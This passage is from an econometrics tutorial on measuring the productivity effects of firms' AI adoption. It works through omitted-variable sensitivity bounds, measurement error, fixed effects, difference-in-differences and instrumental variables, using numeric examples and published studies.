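In 2005, Altonji, Elder and Taber asked how strongly hidden traits would have to be related to the treatment, relative to the observed traits, to account for the whole estimated effect. They regarded a result as robust if this ratio was above 1, reasoning that researchers usually collect the most important controls first. Their calculation assumes that hidden traits explain all the remaining variation in the outcome. Among 45 published results in Oster's sample, the median ratio was 0.74, and only 30% had a ratio above 1.

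Oster extended this into a method for adjusting the estimate itself. A simple approximation is

adjusted estimate ≈ b₁ − d × (b₀ − b₁) × (Rmax − R₁) / (R₁ − R₀)

Here b₀ and R₀ are the AI coefficient and R-squared without the controls, and b₁ and R₁ are the corresponding values with the controls. Rmax is the R-squared the regression would have if it also included the hidden traits. The parameter d measures selection on hidden traits relative to selection on observed ones, and d = 1 means they are equal.

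Suppose that controls lower the AI coefficient from 0.175 to 0.10 and raise R-squared from 0.10 to 0.40. If Rmax is 0.52 and selection is equal, the adjusted estimate is

0.10 − 1 × (0.175 − 0.10) × (0.52 − 0.40) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.07

The observed controls added 0.30 to R-squared and moved the coefficient by 0.075. The hidden traits can add another 0.12, or 40% as much, so they should move the coefficient by another 0.03 if selection on them is as strong as selection on the controls. If selection on hidden traits is anywhere from zero to that strong, the effect lies between 0.07 and 0.10. That selection would have to be about 3.3 times as strong as selection on the controls to reduce the effect to zero.

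The formula works well when the hidden trait is the part of management that a noisy score misses. In the original running example, nothing else affects output, so Rmax is 1. Regressing output on AI alone gives an estimate of 0.175 and an R-squared of 0.28. Adding the 20%-error rating changes these to 0.135 and 0.51. With these figures, the formula gives 0.05, the true effect. The missing part of management is related to adoption and output in the same way as the recorded part, so selection on the two is equal, as the formula assumes.

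### Objections to the adjustment

The researcher has to choose Rmax, and the answer depends heavily on that choice. With the same coefficients and equal selection, the formula gives:

| Rmax | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | −0.05 |

The figure of 0.52 comes from Oster's suggested rule, which sets Rmax at 1.3 times the R-squared with controls, or at 1 if that is lower. Oster chose the multiple at which about 90% of 65 results from randomised experiments would survive the adjustment. About 45% of the non-randomised results survived the same standard. The rule is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't measure how much of the variation among a particular group of firms is due to hidden traits.

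The rule also works poorly for many production functions. Regressions of log sales on labour, capital and materials often have an R-squared above 0.9, because large firms both buy and sell more, so the rule sets Rmax at 1. If new controls raised R-squared from 0.94 to 0.95, the formula would multiply the movement in the AI coefficient by five.

In the German survey, adding controls beyond the three inputs lowered the sales gap from 13.9% to about 5.5%. With equal selection, the approximation implies that hidden traits would need to add only about two-thirds as much to R-squared as those controls did to eliminate the rest. This isn't implausible, since none of the controls measured management directly. But if the software control picked up spending on AI, part of the fall in the gap wasn't due to selection.

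The approximation tends to adjust too little. In published results, Oster found that it usually led to the same conclusion as the exact method but understated the bias by about 40% on average. If the same were true in the worked example, the bias would be 0.05 instead of 0.03, and the adjusted estimate would also be 0.05. A researcher with access to the data should use the exact method, which also accounts for how well the controls predict adoption.

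The most serious objection is that observed traits may reveal little about hidden ones. In the variant of the running example with shrinking markets, controlling perfectly for management moved the estimate from 0.015 to −0.11, away from the true effect of 0.05. Applying the formula would mean assuming that the hidden trait moves the coefficient in the same direction as management did, which would lower the estimate below −0.11, even further from the true effect.

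Some evidence supports equal selection as an upper limit. Oster built data on wages and education in which the true effect was known, then omitted different combinations of family background variables. The adjusted range contained the true effect in 89% of cases, compared with 62% for the ordinary confidence interval. Selection on the omitted variables exceeded selection on the observed ones in 28 of 211 cases, and in 92% of those the omitted variables included the mother's or father's education. Most AI studies have no data on management, which might be as important for firms as parents' education is for wages.

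Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2022), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, object to another assumption, that the hidden traits are uncorrelated with the controls. They note that researchers often consider this implausible, and offer a method that doesn't need it. The assumption is hard to defend for AI, since an innovative culture affects R&D and software spending, two of the usual controls. Oster replies that one can define the hidden trait as whatever the controls don't capture. But that makes it harder to say what equal selection would mean in practice.

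### How strong a hidden trait would have to be

Cinelli and Hazlett describe a hidden trait by two numbers that are easier to interpret. Each is a partial R-squared, the share of the remaining variation that the trait accounts for:

- **R²(adoption)** is its share of the variation in AI adoption that the controls leave unexplained.
- **R²(output)** is its share of the variation in output that AI and the controls leave unexplained.

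The size of the bias is then

standard error × √( df × R²(output) × R²(adoption) / (1 − R²(adoption)) )

The standard error is for the AI coefficient, and df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of firms minus the number of coefficients. The formula is exact for a single hidden trait and gives the largest possible bias for several acting together. It gives the size of the bias but not its direction, so the researcher still has to argue for the sign.

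Suppose the AI coefficient is again 0.10 with controls, with a standard error of 0.02 and 500 degrees of freedom. One control, a management score, explains 5% of the variation in adoption left unexplained by the other controls, and 10% of the variation in output left unexplained by AI and the other controls. Would controlling for an unmeasured trait as strongly related to adoption and output as this score eliminate the result?

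The researcher can't put the 5% and 10% straight into the formula, because omitting the hidden trait distorts the score's own relationship with output. In a simulation by Cinelli and Hazlett, the treatment had no effect and the hidden trait was exactly as strong as the observed one. This shortcut gave an adjusted estimate of 0.31, while the correct calculation gave zero. In the present example, their correction raises the two shares to 5.3% and, at most, 12.3%. The bias is then up to 0.037, which leaves an estimate of 0.063. The same calculation for stronger traits gives:

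| Strength of the hidden trait | Lowest adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| As strong as the management score | 0.063 |
| Twice as strong | 0.024 |
| Three times as strong | −0.019 |

So a trait as strong as the score wouldn't eliminate the result, but one three times as strong could. Such a trait is easier to imagine when the score is noisy. In the running example, true management quality accounts for 17% of the variation in adoption, almost three times the 6% that the rating with 20% errors accounts for.

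Cinelli and Hazlett also propose a single summary, the robustness value. It is the share of the remaining variation in both adoption and output that hidden traits would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. Here it is 20%. In the worst case, where hidden traits explain all of the remaining variation in output, they would need to explain only 4.8% of the remaining variation in adoption. A low p-value is not evidence that an estimate is robust to hidden traits.

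They decline to set a general threshold for the robustness value, because how high it should be depends on what researchers know about how the treatment came about. Their main example studies whether civilians in Darfur who were injured in attacks became more or less willing to make peace. They use gender as the benchmark because attackers singled out women for sexual violence but otherwise knew little about whom they would hit. Within a village, it is hard to think of a hidden trait that would predict injury better than gender did.

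Nobody has such a convincing benchmark for AI adoption. In the British data, management and the other controls together explained only about 2% of the variation in AI use. If the score in the example above explained 2% of the variation in adoption instead of 5%, a hidden trait "as strong as management" would lower the estimate only to 0.078. The result would look safer because the benchmark is weaker. Cinelli and Hazlett warn about this and advise researchers to use only benchmarks they can defend as among the strongest predictors of the treatment or the outcome.

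Some studies use machine learning to choose or combine a large number of controls. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis of omitted-variable bias to these methods. Flexible models can make better use of the available data, but they can't replace data that weren't collected.

### Bounds in practice

Researchers have been slow to adopt formal bounds. Cinelli and Hazlett examined leading political science journals for 2017 and found 64 papers that described a strategy for establishing causation without a randomised experiment. Only four included a formal sensitivity analysis. A robustness value requires only the coefficient, its standard error and the degrees of freedom, so readers can compute one from the published tables of an AI study that doesn't report it.

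*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) commits in advance to sensitivity bounds developed by Rambachan and Roth, in its plan to follow Canadian firms before and after AI adoption. These bounds limit how far adopters and non-adopters could have drifted apart without AI, rather than directly limiting the strength of a hidden trait. For example, researchers can assume that the drift after adoption was no more than some multiple of the largest drift before it. The researchers will also register their hypotheses and tests before anyone examines the outcome data, so that they can't choose the most flattering bound afterwards.

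## Measurement error and firm fixed effects

Errors in the adoption data can bias an estimate even when the regression includes every relevant variable. A manager filling in a survey may not know that the accounts department has bought an AI tool, and another may count a spreadsheet macro as AI. Random mistakes like these pull the estimate towards zero, which can offset an upward bias from omitting management quality. They bias the estimate more when researchers use firm fixed effects, the usual way to remove lasting differences in management.

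### Random errors in recording adoption

Suppose the data in the running example misrecord 20% of adopters and 5% of non-adopters, at random. Of the 40 adopters, 8 then appear as non-adopters, and 3 of the 60 non-adopters appear as adopters. The true groups have average log output per worker of 0.275 and 0.100, so the recorded groups have averages of:

- Recorded adopters: (32 × 0.275 + 3 × 0.100) / 35 = 0.260
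- Recorded non-adopters: (8 × 0.275 + 57 × 0.100) / 65 = 0.122

The estimate falls from 0.175 to 0.138, because each recorded group now contains some firms from the other. In general, random errors multiply the gap by

1 − f − m

where f is the share of recorded adopters that don't use AI, and m is the share of recorded non-adopters that do. Here f is 3/35 and m is 8/65, so the estimate keeps 79% of the gap.

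This is attenuation. The textbook derivation uses a variable that can take any value, such as spending on AI. Let z be true spending and x = z + v the recorded figure, where the error v is unrelated to z and to everything else that affects output. The OLS estimate then tends to

Cov(x, y) / Var(x) = β × Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(v))

Classical measurement error in AI adoption increases the variance of measured adoption, the denominator of the OLS slope, but doesn't change its covariance with the outcome, the numerator. If true adoption has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25, the estimate is 1/1.25, or 80%, of the true effect.

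A yes-or-no variable doesn't fit this derivation exactly. *Identification of Regression Models with a Misclassified and Endogenous Binary Regressor* (2019) points out that its error is always correlated with the true value, because an adopter can only be misrecorded as a non-adopter, and a non-adopter as an adopter. But according to Hausman's *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (2001), Aigner showed in 1973 that the estimate is still too small. Hausman calls the tendency of estimates to be smaller than expected the "Iron Law of Econometrics". In studies of schooling and wages, the resulting bias is often 25% to 33%.

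The same error rates bias the estimate more when few firms use AI. In the German survey, 7% of firms did. If a survey of 1,000 firms with that adoption rate missed 20% of the 70 users and wrongly counted 5% of the 930 non-users as users, almost half of its recorded users would be non-users, and the estimated gap would be only 53% of the true gap.

Attenuation shrinks the whole gap, including the part due to management. In the running example, this brings the estimate closer to the true effect of 0.05 because the management bias is so large. With a management bias of only 0.01, as the British data suggest, the estimate would be 0.06 without recording errors but 0.047 with them, so recording errors would stop it from being an upper bound even though better-managed firms still adopt more.

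Control variables make attenuation worse. If the researcher controls perfectly for management but uses the misrecorded adoption data, the estimate is 0.037, or 73% of the true effect instead of 79%. Management accounts for some of the true differences in adoption but none of the errors, so errors make up a larger share of the remaining variation. When an AI coefficient drops after a researcher adds controls, some of the drop may therefore be attenuation.

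### Errors that depend on the firm

Recording errors may not be random, because a well-managed firm is probably more likely than a disorganised one to know which tools its staff use. Suppose the data miss 3 of the 30 well-managed adopters and 5 of the 10 other adopters, and still wrongly count 5% of non-adopters as adopters. The total number of errors is the same as before, but the estimate rises from 0.138 to 0.178. The missed adopters are mostly badly run firms, so removing them from the adopter group makes the remaining adopters look better.

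Listed companies also have a reason to exaggerate their use of AI. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared what 721 US companies outside the technology industries told investors on earnings calls with the number of AI-related jobs on their employees' résumés. Talk about AI did not predict later AI hiring, even over two years. Buying AI from others does not explain this, because the study counted only statements about current investment in AI within the firm. Companies whose executives' pay depended more on the share price were more likely to increase their AI talk without hiring to match. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers with making false statements about their use of AI, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

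The effect on the estimate depends on which firms exaggerate their AI use. In the running example, the estimate falls from 0.175 to 0.10 if 10 of the less well managed non-adopters claim to use AI, but rises to 0.22 if 10 of the well-managed non-adopters do so instead. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) shows that when errors are non-random, the direction of the bias can't be determined in general, and the estimate can have the wrong sign.

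Company reports to regulators should be more reliable than earnings calls, because the law prohibits materially false statements in them. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* uses these reports and has a language model score each firm's AI adoption from 1 (no evidence of use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business). But a firm can use AI without writing about it. Apple scores 1 in every year from 2016 to 2025, although it presented AI features for its products in June 2025 and AI in specific products counts as a 3.

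The study checked its scores against a Census Bureau survey and against business payments for AI products. Correlations between industry averages ranged from 0.72 to 0.87. They support the industry averages more strongly than the individual scores used in firm-level regressions, because errors for individual firms largely cancel out in an average.

### What the question counts as AI

Survey questions about AI can also be broad enough to include other technology. *Waiting for Takeoff* (Vu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a mandatory Canadian survey whose questions cover machine learning and speech recognition, but also technologies that automate workflows or assist in decision-making. A firm with a data dashboard or a program that forwards invoices might reasonably answer yes.

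If some recorded adopters have only workflow software, the AI coefficient measures the average effect of a mixture of tools. Suppose 60% of recorded adopters have AI that raises log output by 0.05, and the rest have only workflow software that raises it by 0.02. The estimate is then 0.038, even without selection. The bias would be upward if the older workflow software raised output more than AI does, which is possible because firms have had years to learn to use it.

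Firms that use AI also tend to have other digital tools, and if a regression omits these tools, its estimate of the AI effect includes some of theirs. Suppose customer-management software raises log output by 0.04, and 70% of AI users have it, against 30% of non-users. The omitted-variable formula gives an upward bias of 0.04 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.016, about a third of the true AI effect in the running example. Controlling for the software would remove this bias, provided firms didn't buy it because of AI.

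### Revenue in place of output

Random errors in the outcome are less serious. Hausman notes that they make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. But most firm-level studies measure output by revenue, and the difference between the two isn't random. In logs,

revenue = price + quantity

If firms with strong brands can charge more and are also more likely to buy AI, their higher prices bias the AI estimate upward, just as better management would.

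AI can also change a firm's prices. A hotel that uses AI to find out how much each guest will pay may earn more from the same rooms without producing more, so revenue would overstate its productivity gain. Revenue would understate the gain if AI lets a manufacturer make 5% more with the same inputs and competition forces it to cut prices by 3%. Its revenue rises by only about 2%, because customers receive the rest of the gain.

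Revenue per employee, which the S&P 500 study uses, can also rise simply because a company replaces employees with purchased services. Suppose a company with $10 million in revenue and 50 employees replaces five of them with an AI service that costs as much as their wages. Revenue per employee rises from $200,000 to about $222,000, although the company sells the same amount at the same total cost. TFP would show no gain, because its calculation includes the service as a purchased input.

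One solution is to count what firms produce. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied software teams at 718 companies using records of their work. After companies adopted AI agents, which can carry out long tasks semi-autonomously, their programmers added 30% more lines of code. The number of finished tasks rose by a small and statistically insignificant amount, and the estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Reviewing the extra code became a bottleneck. Prices can't distort these figures, but they cover only one department of each company.

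### What firm fixed effects remove and leave

Firm fixed effects give each firm its own intercept, so the regression uses only changes within firms. An economist can get the same estimate by subtracting each firm's average over the years from all its figures. Management that stays the same equals its own average, so it drops out:

(y − firm's average y) = β × (AI − firm's average AI) + (e − firm's average e)

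Suppose the running example covers two years. No firm uses AI in the first, and the 40 adopters start using it in the second. The adopters' average log output per worker rises from 0.225 to 0.275, while the non-adopters' average stays at 0.100. The adopters gained 0.05 more than the non-adopters, which is the true effect. Their advantage in management quality was the same in both years, so it doesn't affect the change.

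In *Information Technology as a Factor of Production*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1995) used firm effects to estimate the returns to IT. Earlier work had found high returns, but they worried that IT spending might only be a marker of firms that were productive for other reasons, such as skilled managers. In data on more than 300 large US firms from 1988 to 1992, a 1% increase in IT was associated with 0.109% more output after controlling for industry. With firm effects, the figure fell to 0.0495% but remained statistically significant. They concluded that differences between firms might account for as much as half of the apparent benefit of IT.

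Firm effects can't remove anything that changes at the same time as adoption. A new chief executive may bring in AI and also fix the firm's delivery schedule. Suppose four of the ten less well managed adopters in the running example get such an executive in the year they adopt, and become well managed, while no non-adopter does. The adopters' average then rises by another 4 × 0.30 / 40 = 0.03, and the fixed-effects estimate is 0.08 instead of 0.05. Brynjolfsson and Hitt suggested giving a firm a new intercept whenever its management changes. The new intercept would absorb the effect of the new executive, but if the firm adopted AI in the same year and kept it, AI's effect in that firm could not be estimated.

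A sudden change in demand can cause the same problem, because firms with growing sales may spend the extra cash on technology. Brynjolfsson and Hitt therefore looked separately at firms whose revenue hadn't grown. IT was associated with at least as much output in those firms as in growing ones, so spare cash is unlikely to explain their whole result.

The S&P 500 study also tried using the previous year's AI score instead of the current one, so that this year's results couldn't have caused the adoption. It acknowledges that this doesn't solve the problem if firms adopt AI because they expect demand to rise, or if the shock that led them to adopt still affects their results a year later.

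### Why fixed effects enlarge attenuation

Fixed effects remove lasting differences between firms, and most true differences in technology use are lasting. Recording errors may be new each year, and these remain. Griliches and Hausman, in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data* (1986), worked out the consequences. For first differences, which use the change from one year to the next, the share of the true effect that survives is

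Var(z) × (1 − r) / (Var(z) × (1 − r) + Var(v))

where r is the correlation between a firm's true values in consecutive years. With a true variance of 1, an error variance of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.25), or 29%. In levels the same data keep 80%.

So if the true effect is 0.10 and there is no selection at all, the pooled estimate is 0.08 and the first-difference estimate is 0.029. A researcher could easily conclude that almost two-thirds of the pooled estimate was due to better management. **A fall from pooled to fixed-effects estimates does not by itself prove upward bias.**

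Subtracting firm averages shrinks the estimate less than taking first differences does when there are more than two years of data and the correlation between true values weakens over time. With five years of data and a correlation that falls from 0.9 to 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66 as the gap between years widens, the estimate would be 43% of the true effect. That is 47% lower than the estimate in levels, even with no selection. In Brynjolfsson and Hitt's data, the estimate was 55% lower. They warned that firm effects magnify measurement error and argued that this error probably biased all their coefficients downward. Their figure of one-half may therefore overstate how much of the benefit was due to differences between firms.

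The two-year version of the running example has both omitted management quality and misrecorded adoption. If the data misrecord 20% of adopters and 5% of non-adopters independently in each year, the first-difference estimate is 0.033 and a simple comparison in the second year gives 0.138. The true effect is 0.05. Fixed effects remove the management bias, but measurement error makes the resulting estimate too low. Griliches and Hausman consider it usual for omitted firm traits to bias the estimate upward and for measurement error to bias it downward.

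The size of the measurement error can be estimated by comparing changes over different lengths of time. Over five years, true technology use changes more than it does over one year, but the errors are no larger. In the example with a true effect of 0.10, five-year differences keep 62% of it. The calculation is:

| | Covariance of the changes in x and y | Variance of the change in x |
|---|---|---|
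| One year | 0.020 | 0.70 |
| Five years | 0.082 | 1.32 |
| Difference | 0.062 | 0.62 |

Dividing 0.062 by 0.62 gives 0.10, the true effect, because the error variance is the same in both rows and cancels out. This assumes that errors are unrelated from year to year and equally large throughout, and that the effect of AI doesn't grow. If firms need several years to benefit from AI, the five-year estimate will be higher even with perfect data, and the effect of learning will look like measurement error. An instrument can also correct for random error, provided the instrument is unrelated to that error.

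Persistent errors do less harm in a model with firm fixed effects. If a firm misunderstands a question in the same way every year, the mistake is part of the firm's average, which the fixed effects remove. But a change in the question can make existing use look like new adoption. After the US Census Bureau broadened its AI question in November 2025, a firm that had used AI for marketing since 2023 would have appeared to adopt it that month.

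Some changes in the S&P 500 scores look like errors. The health insurer Cigna scores 4 in 2018, 1 in 2019 and 4 again in 2020. Boeing rises from 1 to 3 between 2017 and 2019 and then scores 1 in every later year. In a fixed-effects regression, Cigna counts as having abandoned AI for a year, although a change in the wording of its annual report seems more likely.

### The S&P 500 with and without firm effects

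If the main problem were that better firms adopt AI, adding firm effects should lower the estimates. In the S&P 500 study they move in both directions. The table compares firms at the highest level of adoption with firms at the lowest:

| Outcome | Firms | Without firm effects | With firm and year effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log revenue per employee | Technology | 0.280 | −0.075 |
| Log revenue per employee | Other | −0.284 | −0.001 |
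| Net profit margin | Technology | 0.029 | 0.050 |
| Net profit margin | Other | −0.029 | 0.126 |

With firm effects, the gap in revenue per employee among technology firms becomes slightly negative. Random error can shrink an estimate but can't reverse its sign, so this looks like selection on level, meaning that productive technology firms adopted AI most deeply. But the regression with firm effects also controls for the year. AI use and revenue per employee may both have risen over the decade for unrelated reasons, including inflation, which could explain some of the original gap.

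Outside technology, the gap goes from strongly negative to zero. Perhaps firms with low revenue per employee were the ones that adopted, but attenuation would also pull a negative estimate towards zero. Only 19 firms in this group are at the highest level, so a few unusual ones could greatly affect the estimate.

The study found this problem in its estimates for the ratio of market value to the book value of assets. With firm and year effects, deep AI adoption outside the technology sector was associated with a log ratio 0.232 lower. Excluding Align Technology and Paycom reduced the difference to 0.133. Demand for Align's dental products had weakened and Paycom's customer growth had slowed at about the time they adopted AI, and firm effects can't separate the effects of these events from those of AI.

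### Comparing changes before and after adoption

The two-year calculation above, which subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters, is called difference-in-differences. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, the adopters' average productivity would have changed by as much as the non-adopters' did. Adopters can start out more productive, as long as their productivity wasn't already changing at a different rate.

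Researchers usually check whether adopters and non-adopters followed similar trends before adoption. If adopters were already growing faster, the later difference may only continue that trend. A dip just before adoption suggests that firms turned to AI in a bad year and would have recovered anyway. Passing this check doesn't prove that the two groups would have kept following similar trends without AI, since the effect of a new chief executive who arrives together with the AI system wouldn't appear in the earlier data.

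Vu and colleagues applied the method to Canadian firms that answered a survey in both 2019 and 2021. They compared firms that had adopted AI between the two surveys with firms that hadn't, and left out those already using AI in 2019. The adopters' TFP was 10% to 35% higher than the non-adopters' in every year of the study, including the years before adoption. AI can't have caused the earlier gap, unless the 2019 survey missed many users. This is some of the clearest evidence of positive selection on the level of productivity, although TFP here is based on revenue, so higher prices may explain part of the gap.

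What happened after adoption is much less clear. The study estimated how much faster TFP grew among adopters in each year:

| Year | Difference in TFP growth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.52 | 0.22 to 0.82 |
| 2018 | −0.09 | −1.32 to 1.13 |
| 2019 | −0.34 | −1.22 to 0.54 |
| 2020 | 0.64 | 0.16 to 1.11 |
| 2021 | −0.51 | −0.64 to −0.38 |
| 2022 | −0.36 | −0.59 to −0.14 |

The significant difference in 2017, long before these firms adopted AI, suggests that the two groups weren't on parallel paths. The estimates also vary too widely to be plausible effects of AI. The confidence intervals may be too narrow, because the standard errors are clustered by firm size, with only three clusters. Vu and colleagues also didn't know when in 2020 or 2021 each firm adopted, so a firm that started in late 2021 counts as an adopter in 2020. The pandemic fell in the same two years and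 could have affected both technology spending and revenue. In their alternative models, they found no significant change in TFP growth, and concluded there was no conclusive evidence of a short-term effect in either direction.

Misclassification can do more than shrink a difference-in-differences estimate. Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models*, show that if the recorded groups have parallel trends, the estimate equals

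(share of recorded adopters that use AI × their gain) − (share of recorded non-adopters that use AI × their gain)

Suppose a study identifies adopters from job advertisements, so it finds large firms that build their own AI but misses small firms that buy a subscription. If 90% of recorded adopters use AI and gain 0.02 in productivity, while 40% of recorded non-adopters use it and gain 0.08, the estimated effect is 0.018 − 0.032 = −0.014. AI appears to lower productivity although every user gained. If the errors were unrelated to the gains and not too frequent, the estimate would be too small but have the right sign. Denteh and Kédagni recommend reporting a range of possible effects for different error rates.

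*Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment* (2022) points out that even when true adopters and non-adopters have parallel trends, the recorded groups may not if the misclassified firms follow a different trend.

### When firms adopt at different times

When firms adopt AI in different years, a regression with firm and year fixed effects uses some firms that already have AI as the comparison group for firms that are just adopting it. This biases the estimate if the effect of AI grows over time.

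Suppose AI raises a firm's log productivity by 0.02 in the first year and by a total of 0.06 by the second. One firm adopts in 2024 and another in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the later adopter gains 0.02, while the earlier one gains another 0.04. Subtracting the earlier adopter's gain from the later adopter's gives −0.02, so AI seems to have harmed the later adopter. Economists call this the negative-weighting problem, because the regression subtracts part of the earlier adopter's gain. The S&P 500 regressions could have this problem, since those firms adopted at different times over ten years and, according to the study, the effects should change as adoption deepens.

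The remedy is to compare new adopters only with firms that haven't adopted yet. But as AI spreads, these firms become fewer and more unusual. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, think that by 2025 the remaining non-users in Denmark were no longer a credible comparison group.

Firms that adopt late may also differ from early adopters. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing in their data was partly accidental, because security checks, legal approval and trial runs take longer at some companies than at others. This is plausible for differences of a few months, but a company that takes a year to approve a software purchase may be slow at other things too, and slow procurement could be a sign of bad management.

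### Danish employers and Chinese online sellers

Bonin and colleagues studied employment instead of productivity. They identified Danish firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and followed them through monthly payroll records. For each firm, they estimated the employment trend during 2021 and 2022, then measured how far employment later deviated from it. They compared adopters' deviations with those of non-adopters in the same industry and month. This removes lasting differences between firms in both size and growth, whereas ordinary firm fixed effects remove only those in size.

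Adopters and non-adopters both stayed close to their trends before 2023. Two years after adoption, adopters had fallen about 6% further below trend than non-adopters, and the gap reached about 11% by late 2025. The whole decline came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, and was due to less hiring rather than more departures. With annual accounts, which most adoption studies use, the range of uncertainty was about −8% to +5%, too wide to detect the decline.

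Because each trend comes from only two years, a firm that grew unusually fast in 2021 and 2022 will probably fall below its trend later, with or without AI. This would exaggerate the effect if such firms were more likely to adopt. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline, since a firm may plan its AI use and its hiring together. An owner cutting costs, for example, might buy an AI tool and stop recruiting in the same month. Lower employment would mean higher labour productivity if output held up, but the employment figures don't measure output.

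Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, had much better data on adoption. A Chinese e-commerce platform built AI tools into the software that sellers use to run their shops, and its logs record which firms used them and when. Misclassification should therefore be rare, though a seller might also use AI from another company. Among firms with annual sales below 5 million yuan, the study matched adopters with similar non-adopters and compared how their sales changed.

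Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6% and orders by 47.0%. Sales per order therefore rose by only about 3% (1.516/1.470 ≈ 1.03), so most of the growth was in volume and higher prices can explain little of it. Adopters also spent less staff time per order, which suggests that they became more productive as well as larger. But an increase in sales isn't the same as an increase in TFP, because the sellers must have bought or made more goods to fill the orders.

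The estimate would also be too high if adopters had simply taken customers from non-adopters, but Barwick and colleagues found that AI expanded the market.

The timing of adoption is harder to account for. The tools write product listings and suggest new products, so a seller about to expand has a good reason to try them that month. Matching on past sales wouldn't capture such a plan. Some of the 51.6% increase could therefore come from expansions that would have happened anyway, although these would have to be very common to explain most of an increase that large.

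## Instruments, and what a gap between IV and OLS shows

An instrument is a variable that shifts AI adoption and affects productivity only through adoption. With a valid instrument, a researcher doesn't need data on management. Unlike firm fixed effects, instrumental variables (IV) can also remove bias from a new chief executive or an unusually good year, provided the instrument is unrelated to them. In AI studies, researchers often compare IV and OLS estimates to infer the direction of the OLS bias, but that inference needs several assumptions that often fail.

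### How an instrument works

Suppose the government gives 50 of the 100 firms in the running example a voucher towards the cost of AI. Because it chooses them at random, half of the firms in each group are well managed.

| | With voucher | Without voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Well-managed firms using AI | 20 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Less well managed firms using AI | 7 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| All firms using AI | 54% | 26% |
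| Average log output per worker | 0.177 | 0.163 |

There are still 40 adopters, 30 of them well managed, so OLS still gives 0.175. The IV estimate takes three steps:

1. **First stage:** the voucher raises adoption by 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28.
2. **Effect of the voucher on output:** log output per worker is 0.177 − 0.163 = 0.014 higher with the voucher.
3. **Ratio:** 0.014 / 0.28 = 0.05.

The voucher affects output only by getting another 28% of firms to adopt, so dividing its effect on output by 0.28 gives the true effect per adopting firm, 0.05.

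For a single instrument Z, the IV estimate is Cov(Z, y) / Cov(Z, AI). With control variables or several instruments, researchers use two-stage least squares. They predict each firm's adoption from the instruments and controls, then regress output on the prediction and the controls.

IV uses only a small part of the variation in adoption, so it is much less precise than OLS. Its standard error is roughly the OLS standard error divided by the correlation between the instrument and adoption, after controls. That correlation is 0.29 here, so the IV standard error is about 3.5 times as large, and matching the precision of OLS would take about 12 times as many firms.

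### When the exclusion restriction fails

The exclusion restriction requires that the instrument affect productivity only through adoption. Assigning vouchers by lottery doesn't guarantee this. A firm that would have bought AI anyway can use the voucher and spend the money it saves on a new machine, which raises its output without changing its adoption.

More often, the problem is that the instrument is related to management. Substituting the true equation for output, y = α + β AI + γ M + e, into the IV ratio gives, in a large sample,

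estimate → β + γ × Cov(Z, M) / Cov(Z, AI)

provided that Z is unrelated to e. For a yes-or-no instrument, the last ratio is the difference in management between firms with and without the instrument, divided by the difference in their adoption rates.

Suppose the government gives the vouchers to the first firms that apply, and well-managed firms are slightly quicker. Of the firms with vouchers, 53% are well managed, compared with 47% of the others. With a management effect of 0.30 and a true AI effect of 0.05, the estimate depends on the first stage:

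| First stage | Bias | IV estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.064 | 0.114 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The OLS bias was 0.125, from a difference in management of 0.417 between adopters and non-adopters. Here the difference between the groups the instrument compares is only 0.06, but dividing by a first stage of 0.05 makes the IV bias almost three times as large as the OLS bias.

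IV is less biased than OLS only if the instrument's correlation with management is smaller than

r(Z, AI) × r(AI, M)

ignoring signs. In the running example this is 0.29 × 0.41, or about 0.12. With the British adoption rates used earlier, r(AI, M) is only about 0.07, so the instrument's correlation with management would have to be below 0.02. The less OLS is biased, the harder it is to find an instrument that improves on it.

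Researchers usually check that the first-stage F-statistic for the instruments is above 10, because a first stage that is mostly chance pulls IV estimates towards OLS. Estimates that pass this check can still have the bias in the table, because even a first stage of 0.02 has a high F-statistic in a large enough sample.

### Which firms an IV estimate describes

Assume the voucher doesn't deter any firm from adopting AI. Then 13 of every 50 firms adopt with or without the voucher, 23 don't adopt in either case, and 14 adopt only if they get it. The voucher doesn't change what the first two groups do, so it can't be used to estimate AI's effect on those 36 firms. The IV estimate is the average effect on the other 14, a local average treatment effect (LATE) like the one in the Kenyan trial.

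If AI raises log output per worker by 0.05 everywhere, it doesn't matter which firms these are. But if it raises it by 0.12 in well-managed firms and lowers it by 0.02 in the rest, the LATE is

(10 × 0.12 − 4 × 0.02) / 14 = 0.08

because 10 of the 14 firms are well managed. Now replace the voucher with a free adviser who installs the AI system, which appeals mostly to firms that couldn't manage it themselves. Suppose the first stage is still 0.28, but 10 of the 14 firms are less well managed. The LATE is then 0.02.

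One estimate is four times the other, even though both instruments satisfy the exclusion restriction and the firms are the same. A government deciding whether to issue more vouchers would want the 0.08, since it measures the effect on firms that adopt because of a voucher. Neither estimate is the average effect on all firms (0.05) or on adopters (0.085).

### When IV is above OLS

An IV estimate can be higher than the OLS estimate for at least five reasons. Researchers often infer one of them, that less productive firms are the ones that adopt AI, which would bias OLS downward.

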